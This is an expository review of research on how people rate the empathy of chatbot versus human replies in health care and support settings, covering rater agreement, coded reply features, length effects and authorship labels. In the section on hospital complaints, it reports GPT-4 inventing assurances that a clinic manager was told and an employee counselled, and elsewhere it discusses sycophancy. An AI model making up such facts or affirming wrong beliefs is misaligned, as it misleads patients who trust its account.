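A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Each disagreement is weighted by the square of its size, so on a five-point scale, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5. If the observed disagreement averages 0.8 and chance would give 2.0, kappa is 1 − 0.8/2.0, or 0.6.

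The experts' median kappa with one another was 0.58. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well, with a median of 0.60 against the experts' middle rating. The crowdworkers reached only 0.33. (The paper's discussion section gives 0.20, but the published table supports 0.33.) Agreement varied widely from question to question.

| What the raters judged | Experts with each other | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowdworkers |
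|---|---|---|---|
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Exploring the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Effort put into the reply | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Making the person feel cared for | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Empathy, as a single question | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
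| Communicating an understanding | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts agreed most about things they could point to in a reply, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed much less about whether a reply communicated understanding, which is central to cognitive empathy and to the usual definition of empathy in health care. More training would probably help. Kumar and colleagues gave their experts little or no training for this task, and they cite research in which trained coders reached 0.73 on a similar measure of agreement, using a related scale.

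Crowdworkers also gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter responded to a person's trouble by saying that everyone wishes things were different. The experts called this dismissive. One crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions, another that it encouraged them to say more, and a third that it demonstrated understanding. Only the fourth agreed with the experts. Many of the chatbot studies rely on untrained raters like these. Averaging several raters' scores reduces the effect of any one odd reading but doesn't remove a shared bias, and in this study the crowd's average still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other.

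Experts don't necessarily rate empathy as the receiver would. For one of the four sets, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of its nine questions, the crowdworkers came closer to those ratings than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. The researchers warn that the crowdworkers and the support seekers may both have given polite, inflated scores. Even so, 0.11 is very low. If only the receiver can judge empathy, the experts were mostly agreeing with one another about something other than empathy.

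Raters can also agree on a wrong judgement. The three experts agreed well on how much effort had gone into a reply, but they could all give the top effort score to a chatbot reply that had taken almost no effort.

### Ratings and the clinician's own empathy

For human clinicians, researchers can compare patients' empathy ratings with the clinicians' self-reports. Bernardo and colleagues (2018) compared doctors' scores on self-report empathy questionnaires with ratings by their patients and found no correlation (*Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments*). Howcroft and colleagues also cite evidence that health professionals and the people they care for rate empathy differently.

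The missing correlation doesn't prove that the patients were wrong. Doctors may overrate their own empathy, or may care a great deal but show it badly. Patients may be reacting to a long wait or to bad news. Neither questionnaire measures a doctor's disposition directly, and a single study may have been too small or too noisy to detect a weak relationship.

Still, these patients had heard the doctor's voice and seen how the doctor reacted to them, and their ratings did not match the doctor's self-description. A stranger who reads 50 words on a forum has far less to go on. If that stranger gives the reply a 2 for empathy, the reply probably seemed cold, but the rating is weak evidence that the doctor is a cold person.

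## The wording that earns high ratings

People who rate written replies see only the words, so the wording should explain the chatbots' lead. Two teams have looked for the reasons by coding replies, which means marking whether or where a reply contains a feature such as reassurance or advice.

### Thirteen features of the forum replies

Ruben and colleagues randomly selected 65 questions from the 2023 forum study, each with the physician's reply and the chatbot's. Eleven trained undergraduates coded the replies without knowing who had written them, and nobody mentioned chatbots during their training. Five or six coders scored each reply on 13 features, from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present), and the researchers averaged the coders' scores.

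| Feature | Chatbot | Physicians | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeming hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalised or active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encouraging follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Clear structure | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgemental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
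| Validating emotions or expressing concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Psychosocial or emotional information | 1.65 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Praise for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |
| Medical jargon | 1.28 | 1.28 | −0.01 |

The features most people would call warm are in the lower half of the table. The chatbot validated, praised and reassured more than the physicians, but the bigger differences were in signs that the writer had read the question properly and taken time over it. The chatbot's average score for validation was below the middle of the scale. These results fit the forum study's head injury reply, which scored highly for empathy although it expressed no sympathy.

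(As with the team's d for empathy, dividing by the standard deviation of the scores themselves changes these values, to about 0.95 for validation and −2.7 for seeming rushed.)

The ratings in the table partly reflect the length of the replies. A 17-word reply will almost inevitably seem rushed, and Ruben and colleagues told the coders to consider how often a feature appeared as well as how strongly. The chatbot's replies in the forum study were about four times as long as the physicians'.

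The researchers then grouped features that tended to occur together and tested how well the groups predicted the empathy ratings that online participants had given the same replies. One group, which they called relationship-oriented, consisted of validation, reassurance, active listening, praise, emotional information and non-judgemental language. Replies that scored higher on it got higher empathy ratings, whether a physician or the chatbot had written them. Together, the groups explained 62% of the variance in the ratings of physicians' replies but only 22% for the chatbot's.

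The coded features explained little of the variation in the chatbot's empathy ratings, even though those ratings varied about as much as the physicians'. The chatbot's replies were more alike than the physicians' on some features, which may have limited how much those features could predict. Scores for seeming rushed, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.31 for the chatbot and 0.60 for the physicians. But the chatbot's replies varied more than the physicians' in validation (0.81 against 0.45).

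A more likely reason is that readers want some minimum of attention and the chatbot nearly always provides it. Among the physicians' replies, the coded features probably separate hurried one-line replies from proper answers, a difference that matters a great deal to readers. When every reply is a proper answer, ratings may depend on things the coders did not score, such as whether the news was frightening or whether the reply addressed the patient's question. Chance also affects the ratings, since only about 11 participants rated each reply.

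None of this establishes that adding a feature, such as a sentence of validation, would raise a reply's rating.

### Ten tactics and a template

Gueorguieva and colleagues coded replies phrase by phrase, which allowed them to study the order in which writers do things. They sorted phrases into ten tactics. Seven of these matter most for their results, and each has a letter:

- X, emotional expression: the writer's own reaction, such as "I'm so sorry"
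- P, paraphrasing: restating the person's situation or feelings
- V, validation: treating the feelings as normal or reasonable
- E, empowerment: praising the person's character or ability to cope
- A, advice
- I, information
- R, reappraisal: suggesting another way to see the situation

The other three are self-disclosure (sharing a similar experience), assistance (offering to do something personally) and questioning.

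In the first of two studies, three people developed the coding scheme and one of them coded most of the 593 replies, of which 290 came from writers with a psychology background and 303 from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The second study used an LLM to code the replies, which made possible a much larger sample of 1,000 replies from Reddit users and 2,962 from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3.

Writing each reply as a string of letters makes it possible to search for patterns with regular expressions, a notation that programmers use to search text. The researchers' opening pattern is

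`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+`

The `^` marks the start of the reply. A question mark means the item before it may appear once or not at all, so `X?` is an optional expression of emotion. Square brackets match any one of the letters inside, and a plus sign means one or more in a row, so `[PV]+` matches P, V, PV, VPV and so on. The full pattern describes a reply that may begin with sympathy, then paraphrases or validates, may add some emotion or encouragement, and moves on to advice, information or more paraphrasing.

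The full template extends this opening with `[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`, so the reply returns to comfort and then to practical matters, twice. A shorter reply also fits if it ends at one of the earlier stages. Here is how the template fits an invented reply to someone waiting for a biopsy result.

| Phrase | Tactic | Part of the template |
|---|---|---|
| I'm so sorry to hear this. | X | `X?` |
| You've waited nine days and you can't sleep. | P | `[PV]+` |
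| Anyone would be on edge. | V | `[PV]+` |
| You could ring the clinic tomorrow and ask when to expect a call. | A | `[AIP]+` |
| Results often take up to two weeks. | I | `[AIP]+` |
| A long wait doesn't mean that the news is bad. | R | `[VXER]+` |
| A short walk before bed might help you sleep. | A | `[AIP]+` |

The string for the reply is XPVAIRA. The opening pattern matches the first five of its seven letters, or 71% of the reply, and the longer template matches all of it. A friend's reply that began "My sister waited three weeks for hers" would fail to match at the first phrase, because the template doesn't include self-disclosure.

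The researchers measured how many replies each pattern matched.

| Replies by | Opening pattern | Full template |
|---|---|---|
| Writers with a psychology background | 61.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| Reddit users | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 68.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.9% | 82.9% |
| Qwen 3 | 61.9% | 59.9% |

The researchers built the template from the first study's replies, so the match rates of 83% to 90% for those models are probably slightly inflated. The second study is the fairer test because its replies weren't used to build the template. In that study, the full template matched 60% to 83% of AI replies and covered 81% to 91% of the average matching reply.

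The opening pattern is fairly loose, since almost any reply that acknowledges the problem and then gives advice will match it. Some of the writers with a psychology background may also have learned it in their training, so it is not surprising that 61% of them used it. A few may have used AI, as the researchers discarded the obvious cases but could not rule out others. The stronger evidence is that the models kept to the pattern for the rest of the reply much more often than people did.

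The instructions may account for part of this difference. In the first study, the human writers had to reply as a close friend would, while the models were prompted to reply as a peer supporter. Close friends talk about themselves and offer to visit. Some raters may also have found it a bit odd for a stranger to write like a close friend, which would have lowered the human scores.

Even so, the models hardly ever did some things that people do. In the first study, 17% of the human replies disclosed a personal experience, and none of the models' replies did. In the second, 68% of the Reddit replies did. GPT-4 Turbo never offered personal help and asked a question in only 6% of its replies. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* found that physicians on a telehealth site often answered a first message with a series of questions, as if taking a history,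 while ChatGPT and Gemini typically listed possible explanations. When the chatbots did ask something, they nearly always gave an answer as well. Raters who judge a single reply will tend to prefer one that already contains an answer.

### What the template leaves out

Even GPT-3.5's replies from 2022 can follow the template, as in its reply to the 28-year-old with a possible narrowed aorta. The reply opens with sympathy, restates the worry and calls the anxiety understandable. It then alternates between information about the condition and advice to see a cardiologist, returns to how difficult this time must be, and ends with more advice. Its string is roughly XPVIAIAVA, all of which fits the template.

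But ChatGPT never mentions the average life expectancy of 35 that had frightened the patient. The physician, who also opens with sympathy, explains that the figure describes people who never get treatment, that the patient seems to have none of the serious complications so far, and that the patient should not expect to die suddenly. A count of tactics would make the two replies look similar, because both contain information and something like reassurance, but only the physician's would have changed what the patient believed about the next seven years.

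Most studies also can't show whether a template loses its appeal with repetition. Participants in Ruben and colleagues' study read one reply each, and Gueorguieva and colleagues' raters read four to eight, from a mix of writers. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect the pattern to become noticeable after several conversations. Ruben and colleagues note that patients may have liked the chatbot's phrases partly because they seldom hear them from doctors, and that the effect could fade once every clinic's messages contain them.

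Using the same pattern everywhere also ignores part of the situation. Gueorguieva and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to affirm users even when the users are wrong. The validation that is kind to someone waiting for a biopsy result is harmful to someone convinced that their doctor is poisoning them.

### How much is due to length?

The simplest explanation for the ratings is that chatbots write more. Yong's team compared GPT-4's replies to complaints with those of patient relations officers at a Singapore hospital. GPT-4's replies averaged 238 words and the staff's 76. Across all the replies, each extra word was associated with an increase of 0.019 points out of 10 for empathy. For the other three scores, the increase was between 0.015 and 0.017 points.

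GPT-4 wrote 162 more words on average, which at 0.019 points per word comes to about 3.1 points. The gap in median empathy was 4 points (8 against 4), so length seems to explain about three quarters of it.

This calculation is nearly circular, however. The replies form two clusters, with GPT-4's long and highly rated and the staff's short and poorly rated. A straight line through both clusters has to rise by roughly the gap in their average scores, whatever caused that gap. If every staff reply had been 76 words long and every GPT-4 reply 238, the slope would be the gap in average scores divided by 162, and multiplying that slope by 162 would give back the whole gap.

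Yong's team also analyzed the effect of word count separately from that of authorship. Length accounted for about 0.7 points in the scores for appropriateness, quality and satisfaction, or roughly a quarter of the 3-point gaps in their medians. The team reports no significant effect of length on empathy scores.

Longer replies scored higher among those written by staff, while GPT-4's replies scored high whatever their length. The team suggests that a reply needs a minimum length, beyond which extra words add little. That would also explain why features predicted ratings better for the forum physicians than for the chatbot. But GPT-4 had a limit of 250 words, or 350 for complicated cases, so its replies may not have varied enough in length to show an effect.

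One staff reply, to the only complaint that directly alleged medical negligence, was 195 words long. It scored higher than the other staff replies as a group, but lower than six GPT-4 replies of between 181 and 212 words. Its median empathy rating was 6, the same as that of a staff reply of only about 95 words to a complaint about a rude receptionist.

In its answer to the complaint about the receptionist, GPT-4 assured the patient that the clinic manager had been told immediately and that the employee had since received counselling. The team describes giving GPT-4 only the complaint and some instructions about its role and the reply's length, so GPT-4 must have made this up. The staff's reply also mentioned counselling, presumably because it had happened. Raters could not tell the difference, and GPT-4's reply had a median of 8 for empathy. A longer reply has more room for statements like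 this, which may be false but can make the writer seem to care about the patient.

*Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025) also found that longer replies tended to score higher. It introduced the Chatbot Compassion Quotient, nine invented situations such as telling a patient that the laboratory had lost a blood sample. Health professionals in the UK, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Claude each wrote replies, and 30 people rated them for compassion from 1 to 5. Both chatbots averaged 4.1 and the professionals 2.6. Length explained about 48% of the variation in the replies' average scores, but here too the long replies came mostly from chatbots, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of length from that of authorship.

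The professionals also had little reason to try hard. They were paid modestly through a crowdsourcing site and spent between 8 and 15 minutes on all nine situations, less than two minutes each. The lowest-scoring reply, about the blood sample, was four short sentences ending in "Sorry about that." Claude wrote the highest-scoring reply, to a patient frustrated by a long wait in an emergency department. Claude apologised, explained the delay, offered a blanket, water and snacks, and promised personal updates.

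The raters also guessed which replies came from AI. The chatbots' lead tended to be largest in situations where more than 60% of raters spotted the AI reply, so recognising AI does not seem to have put them off. Perhaps features such as thoroughness and repeated offers of help make a reply both likeable and easy to recognise as a chatbot's.

The most direct way to test whether length explains the higher ratings is to ask a chatbot for short replies. Soroudi, Gozali and colleagues (2024) did this with ten patient questions in *Comparing Provider and ChatGPT Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions*. Two medical students rated ChatGPT's replies 2.9 out of 5 for empathy on average, compared with 2.0 for those from surgeons and other clinicians. Accounts of the brief replies conflict. In one, they did not score significantly higher than the clinicians' replies, which would support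 the length explanation. In an earlier conference abstract from Soroudi's team, they did, but the abstract gives identical averages for the brief replies and for all of ChatGPT's replies, which looks like a copying error. Even if the first account is right, ten questions are too few to conclude that the advantage disappeared.

ChatGPT's brief replies were no easier to read than its replies overall. On the Flesch scale, where higher scores mean easier text, its brief replies averaged 35, all its replies averaged 36, and the clinicians' replies averaged 53.

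In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, which concerns weight-loss surgery, patients found the physicians' replies slightly too short and the model's slightly too long. On a scale where 1 was far too short, 3 was ideal and 5 was far too long, the physicians' replies averaged 2.4 and the model's 3.4. The patients also rated the model's replies higher for empathy, 4.1 against 3.2.

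The best evidence that length doesn't fully explain the ratings is Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, in which human writers averaged 234 words but scored lower for empathy than Llama 3.1, which averaged 147, and Qwen 2.5, which averaged 166. GPT-3.5 also scored higher than physicians on the cancer questions from Reddit, with replies of nearly equal length. Length probably matters most when human replies are very short, as many were in the first forum study. The chatbot's lead in that study shrank but did not disappear when the comparison was limited to longer physician replies.

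### Thornton's wisdom of the crowd

If length explains only part of the ratings, models must also be good at choosing what to write. Mark Thornton, a psychologist at Dartmouth College, gives the models little credit for this. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026), he compares their success to the wisdom of the crowd, the tendency of a group's average judgement to be more accurate than those of most of its members.

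The classic example is a livestock fair in 1906, where the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses about an animal's weight. Individual guesses varied widely, but their average was very close. Averaging works because independent errors, some too high and others too low, tend to cancel out, but it doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares. If single guesses typically miss by 50 kilograms, the average of 100 independent guesses typically misses by 50/√100, or 5 kilograms.

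A model trained on millions of comforting messages learns what they have in common, such as acknowledging the problem and offering some help. Individual errors, such as a tactless joke, a lecture or a long story about a divorce, drop out. Thornton calls the result "a synthesis of human empathy" in APS Observer's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, and thinks the mechanism is no more mysterious than averaging people's guesses about a cow.

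Some of the coding results support this. Gueorguieva and colleagues ranked the tactics by how often each writer used them, and the models' rankings were almost the same as those of the writers with a psychology background (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). The models also resembled one another, even though three different companies had trained them, as one would expect if they had all learned from much the same human writing.

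Learning to predict text does not by itself make a model write an average reply. A model that had learned exactly how people reply, and then produced replies at random in the same proportions, would sound like a different person each time and would be curt as often as people are. To get something like an average, a further step has to make the model favour the most typical or most welcome replies. That step could be a prompt asking for an empathic reply, settings that make the model choose likelier words, or preference training.

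If the models are averaging human writing, the result also depends on whose writing they average. Their replies look much more like those of writers with a psychology background than those of ordinary Reddit users, and the two groups of people used tactics in fairly different proportions (a correlation of 0.37). Two thirds of the Reddit users talked about their own experiences, which the first three models never did. A simple average of forum posts ought to include some self-disclosure. Its absence suggests that later training or the prompt removed it, perhaps because developers don't want a chatbot to invent a personal history.

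Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* are less decisive. The researchers also compared crisis responders with other people whose replies they had picked for quality. Raters found the picked replies no less compassionate than the crisis responders', and rated the AI's replies above both. This is compatible with Thornton's explanation, since a crowd's average can beat even good individuals, but it is also what we would expect from a model that developers had trained to please raters.

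Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by comparing a model before and after preference training. Developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen have released both versions. The earlier version only continues text, so researchers would need to give it a few example posts with replies, varied enough not to supply the template. Both versions would then write replies of the same length to the same posts. Blinded raters would score the replies, and coders would mark the tactics. If Thornton is right, the earlier version should already follow the template and score nearly as well as the later one. If its replies vary as much as people's and only the later version scores well, preference training is the better explanation.

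A second experiment could be run without a model. Twenty people would each answer the same post, and an editor would combine only the elements that most of them had included. Raters would then compare the combined reply with the 20 originals, all cut to the same length. If they rated the combined reply as more empathetic than nearly all the originals, a crowd effect would be enough to produce high empathy ratings. Preference training might still produce them in actual chatbots, or both explanations could be partly right, with human writing supplying the comforting phrases and preference training making the model use them nearly every time.

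## What telling readers that AI wrote the reply changes

Researchers test whether wording alone decides how empathetic a reply seems by varying the authorship label, which may be false, separately from the actual source. If it did, readers would rate the same reply the same way whoever they thought wrote it.

### Four groups of readers

In the experiment by Ruben and colleagues, the 1,454 participants gave these average ratings for empathy, from 1 to 5:

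| Who wrote the reply | Labelled as a chatbot's | Labelled as a physician's |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Replies scored an average of 0.30 points higher when labeled as a physician's than when labeled as a chatbot's (0.35 for the chatbot's replies and 0.25 for the physicians'). The actual source mattered much more, with the chatbot's replies scoring an average of 1.02 points higher than the physicians' (0.97 under the chatbot label and 1.07 under the physician label).

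When replies are labelled honestly, the chatbot leads by 0.72 points (3.30 − 2.58). This lead always equals the effect of the source minus the effect of the label (here 1.02 − 0.30), because the chatbot's wording raises its rating and the AI label lowers it. Disclosure would cancel the lead only if the label affected ratings as much as the wording does.

The chatbot label had its largest effect on trust, lowering ratings by 0.36 points. When replies were labelled honestly, the chatbot's lead on trust was only 0.46 points. The label had a smaller effect on ratings of information quality, about 0.19 points.

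The four averages are hard to reconcile with the same article's overall averages of 3.25 for the chatbot and 2.60 for the physicians. An overall average should normally fall between the averages for the two labels, but the chatbot's is lower than both of its label averages (3.30 and 3.65), and the physicians' is higher than both of theirs (2.33 and 2.58). The two analyses may have used different sets of ratings. The chatbot scores higher in both, but the size of its lead is less certain than the table suggests.

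### Readers who misremembered the label

The four groups also differed greatly in size. The two groups that saw the chatbot label had 246 and 230 people, while the two that saw the physician label had 503 and 475. Random assignment to equal groups would almost never produce totals of 476 and 978.

Ruben and colleagues don't explain the imbalance in the main text, but their exclusions are a likely cause. They recruited 2,484 people and kept those who passed an attention check, summarised the patient's question accurately and correctly recalled who had supposedly written the reply. If recruits were split evenly between the two labels, 38% of those who saw the chatbot label stayed in the analysis, compared with 79% of those who saw the physician label.

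The instructions may have contributed to this by telling everyone that the question came from the AskDocs forum. Someone who missed the label would naturally guess that a physician had replied, which was true in two of the four groups.

Excluding people after they have read the reply can create a label effect where there was none. Suppose 100 people see each label, and in both groups half rate the reply 4 and half rate it 3. The label has changed nobody's rating, and both groups average 3.5. But 30 of the people who gave a 4 under the chatbot label found the reply so kind that they later misremember it as a physician's, and 10 of those who gave a 3 make the same mistake. Excluding these 40 people leaves the chatbot group with an average of (20 × 4 + 40 × 3) / 60, or 3.33. The chatbot label now seems to lower ratings by 0.17 points, more than half the effect that Ruben and colleagues found.

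The bias could also go the other way, for example if people who disliked the reply were more likely to forget the label. A safer analysis would keep everyone in their originally assigned group. This would probably understate the label's effect, since some participants never noticed it, but it would preserve the random assignment. The comparison between actual sources is much less vulnerable because its groups are nearly equal in size, with 721 people reading a chatbot's reply and 733 reading a physician's.

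### Relationship advice

Festor and colleagues ran two labelling experiments with their 100 pieces of relationship advice. In the first, 641 participants each read five texts, which the researchers labelled as human, as AI or not at all. The researchers had excluded almost a third of the original recruits for misremembering the label. In the second experiment, which had 500 participants, they dropped the unlabelled group and repeated the label on every page, with a small icon of a person or a robot.

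The table gives the differences in points on a five-point scale, calculated from the group averages. Each cell lists the figure from the first experiment, then the one from the second.

| Rating | AI text minus human text | Human label minus AI label | AI's lead with honest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.44 / 0.57 | 0.17 / 0.29 | 0.27 / 0.28 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.52 / 0.67 | 0.12 / 0.19 | 0.40 / 0.48 |
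| Motivational empathy | 0.32 / 0.35 | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.15 |
| Emotional empathy | −0.10 / −0.06 | 0.13 / 0.33 | −0.23 / −0.39 |

Festor and colleagues conclude that the evidence for a bias against AI-labelled text is limited. None of the label effects was statistically significant in the first experiment, but the effects on overall quality and emotional empathy were significant in the second.

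This conclusion depends partly on the strict significance threshold of p < 0.01. In the second experiment, the p-values were 0.012 for motivational empathy and 0.04 for cognitive empathy, so both results would be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. All eight gaps favoured the human label, and they were larger when the label was easier to notice. Uneven exclusions are unlikely to explain the gaps in the second experiment, where 255 people saw the AI label and 245 saw the human one.

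Emotional empathy is the exception to the usual AI advantage. Whether a human or an AI actually wrote the reply made no significant difference to its rating for emotional empathy, and when replies were labeled accurately, those by humans were rated higher than those by AI.

Even so, participants who knew that AI had written a text neither agreed nor disagreed, on average, that its author seemed to have similar feelings or experiences (mean rating 3.05). The AI label may have been less convincing because the researchers had picked texts that sounded human.

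For all four ratings, the unlabelled group's averages were closer to those under the human label than to those under the AI label. The differences were small, but they suggest that readers treat unlabelled advice much as they treat advice from a person. If so, a chatbot's ratings in blinded studies are close to what it would get if readers were told a person wrote the replies, and slightly higher than if they were told AI did.

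### Similar gaps, very different effect sizes

Ruben and colleagues report a partial eta squared of 0.17 for the label's effect on empathy, which is large by the usual benchmarks. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, the partial eta squared values for the label were 0.01 or less. The raw gaps were much closer, at 0.30 points in Ruben and colleagues' study and between 0.12 and 0.17 in Festor and colleagues' experiment.

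The effect sizes differ so much because the two teams analysed different things. For a comparison of two labels, partial eta squared is

η² = F / (F + df)

where F is the test statistic and df, the degrees of freedom, depends on how many separate units the analysis compares. Ruben and colleagues report an F of 12.08 with 59 degrees of freedom, which gives 12.08 / 71.08 = 0.17. With 1,454 individual ratings there would have been over a thousand degrees of freedom. A figure of 59 indicates that they first averaged the ratings for each patient's question and then compared the averages for about 60 questions.

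Festor and colleagues analysed individual ratings. In their second experiment, the label's effect on emotional empathy had an F of 11.45, almost the same as the 12.08 in Ruben and colleagues' study. The raw gaps in ratings were also nearly the same, at 0.33 and 0.30 points. But Festor and colleagues' test had about 281 degrees of freedom, so its partial eta squared was only 0.04.

Averaging removes much of the disagreement between readers, so it inflates partial eta squared. Suppose the individual empathy ratings in Ruben and colleagues' experiment had a standard deviation of 1.2, about the same as ratings of human-written advice in Festor and colleagues' experiments. A gap of 0.30 points would then give a Cohen's d of 0.25. With two equal groups, the label would explain d² / (d² + 4) of the variation, or about 1.5%. Knowing the label would help very little in predicting one person's rating,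 even though it shifts the average.

### Replies to people's own problems

In the experiments described so far, participants judged replies to somebody else. In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak tested people who had asked for support themselves. Participants described a complicated situation in their own lives, and either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat wrote a reply. The researchers kept the human and AI replies to similar lengths. The original participants then read their reply, with a label that correctly or incorrectly identified its source as a human or AI, and rated how heard it made them feel, meaning how understood, validated and cared for.

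AI replies made people feel more heard, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. According to a news release from the researchers' university, USC (2024), the two effects essentially cancelled out.

The experiment's public data show where they did not cancel out. *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean teaching page on statistics, reanalyses the ratings of 455 participants and reports a sum of squares for each effect, which measures how much variation the effect explains. For two groups of equal size, the gap between their averages is 2 × √(sum of squares / number of people). The label's effect on feeling heard has a sum of squares of 55.8, so the gap is 2 × √(55.8 / 455), or about 0.70 points on a seven-point scale. The same formula gives the other gaps, and all are approximate because the groups were not exactly equal in size.

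| Rating | Gain from AI's text | Loss from the AI label | AI's lead with honest labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| How accurately the reply captured what they said | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| How well the responder understood them | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Feeling heard | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Connection to the responder | 0.67 | 0.96 | −0.28 |

AI-written text raised every rating by about the same amount, but labelling a reply as AI lowered some ratings almost three times as much as others. The drop was smallest for accuracy, which people could check against their own account, and largest for connection, which depends on who wrote the reply. People therefore rated an honestly labelled AI reply as more accurate about their situation than a human reply, but felt less connected to its writer.

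*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people in which AI wrote every reply and only the label, human or AI, varied. People found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they believed a person had written them, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions. These effects held across different reply lengths, delays and language models.

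In one of these studies, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while an AI or another participant supposedly wrote back. The human label raised empathy ratings by 0.34 standard deviations. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated the study with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 272 participants, and found a slightly larger effect of 0.47. In the replication, the average ratings on a scale up to 10 were 9.15 under the human label and 8.46 under the AI label. (Zhao's text gives 8.94 and 8.03, but the statistical output supports the first pair.) People who thought an AI had answered still found the reply very empathetic.

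Rubin and colleagues also asked participants who were told a person had written their reply whether they thought AI had helped. The more help they suspected, the less empathetic and supportive they found the reply. These suspicions were not randomly assigned, so suspecting AI could have lowered the ratings, or a poor impression of the reply could have raised suspicion. A reply that felt generic may have seemed both cold and likely to come from AI. Zhao found a weaker relationship in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

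The average of 0.54 from *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* is for the effect of who actually wrote the reply. Ong and colleagues treat the effect of the label as a separate question.

The individual experiments suggest that the label matters more to people who receive a reply than to onlookers. Recipients' ratings shifted by 0.34 and 0.47 standard deviations in two versions of one study, and by about 0.5 in Yin and colleagues' data. The two significant label effects for onlookers in Festor and colleagues' second experiment were 0.21 and 0.26. The experiments differ in other ways, but someone with a real problem would plausibly care more about who is answering.

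### Choosing who replies

People who want support usually have to decide where to look for it before they read a reply. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) gave participants this choice repeatedly. In the first three of their four studies, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each one, they chose a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", then read and rated a reply that really came from that source.

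| Study | Participants | Situations | Writers of the human replies | Chose human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online | 20 imagined | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | 20 imagined | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | 16 imagined | Crisis responders and selected online writers | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 online | 6 of their own | Online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

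Raters judged the overall quality of the reply in the first study and its empathy in the others. In the fourth study, participants described six real situations, chose a source for each, and later received replies to up to two of them.

In every study, participants preferred humans but rated AI higher, the pattern that Cameron and Wenger described. AI kept its lead even though participants knew who had written each reply, as in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments.

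The preference for humans was consistent but weak. In the second study, a typical student picked the human deck about 12 times out of 20. About 69% of the students chose humans more often, 16% chose AI more often and 14% split evenly. If every student had the same 57.8% chance of picking the human deck each time, chance alone would produce a split of about 69%, 18% and 14%, so the result doesn't show that one student in six prefers AI. In the first and fourth studies, people's choices were more consistent from one situation to the next, and about a quarter chose AI most of the time. Some of that quarter probably do prefer AI.

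AI's lead in the ratings also depends on who wrote the human replies. It was more than 0.8 points when five research assistants wrote them all, 40 each, but only 0.18 points against replies that earlier researchers had selected for quality or collected from crisis responders. The lead may also be affected by participants rating only the replies they had chosen to receive. If they took their most painful problems to a person and their minor ones to AI, the human writers would have had a harder task.

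The choices may partly reflect curiosity, because participants lost nothing by picking from both decks. Festor and colleagues report that in a study by Rubin and colleagues, people who could have an AI's reply immediately were still willing to wait significantly longer for one from a person. But Wenger points out in Penn State's interview that AI may be most valuable when no human is available, a situation none of these choices covers.

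### Why the label lowers ratings

One explanation is that people want their feelings to be shared, and they believe AI can't do this because it has no feelings. The ratings fit this explanation. The AI label lowered ratings of connection most in Yin and colleagues' data, and ratings of emotional empathy most in Festor and colleagues' second experiment. In Zhao's replication, it significantly lowered ratings of emotional and motivational empathy but not of cognitive empathy. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing feelings and caring.

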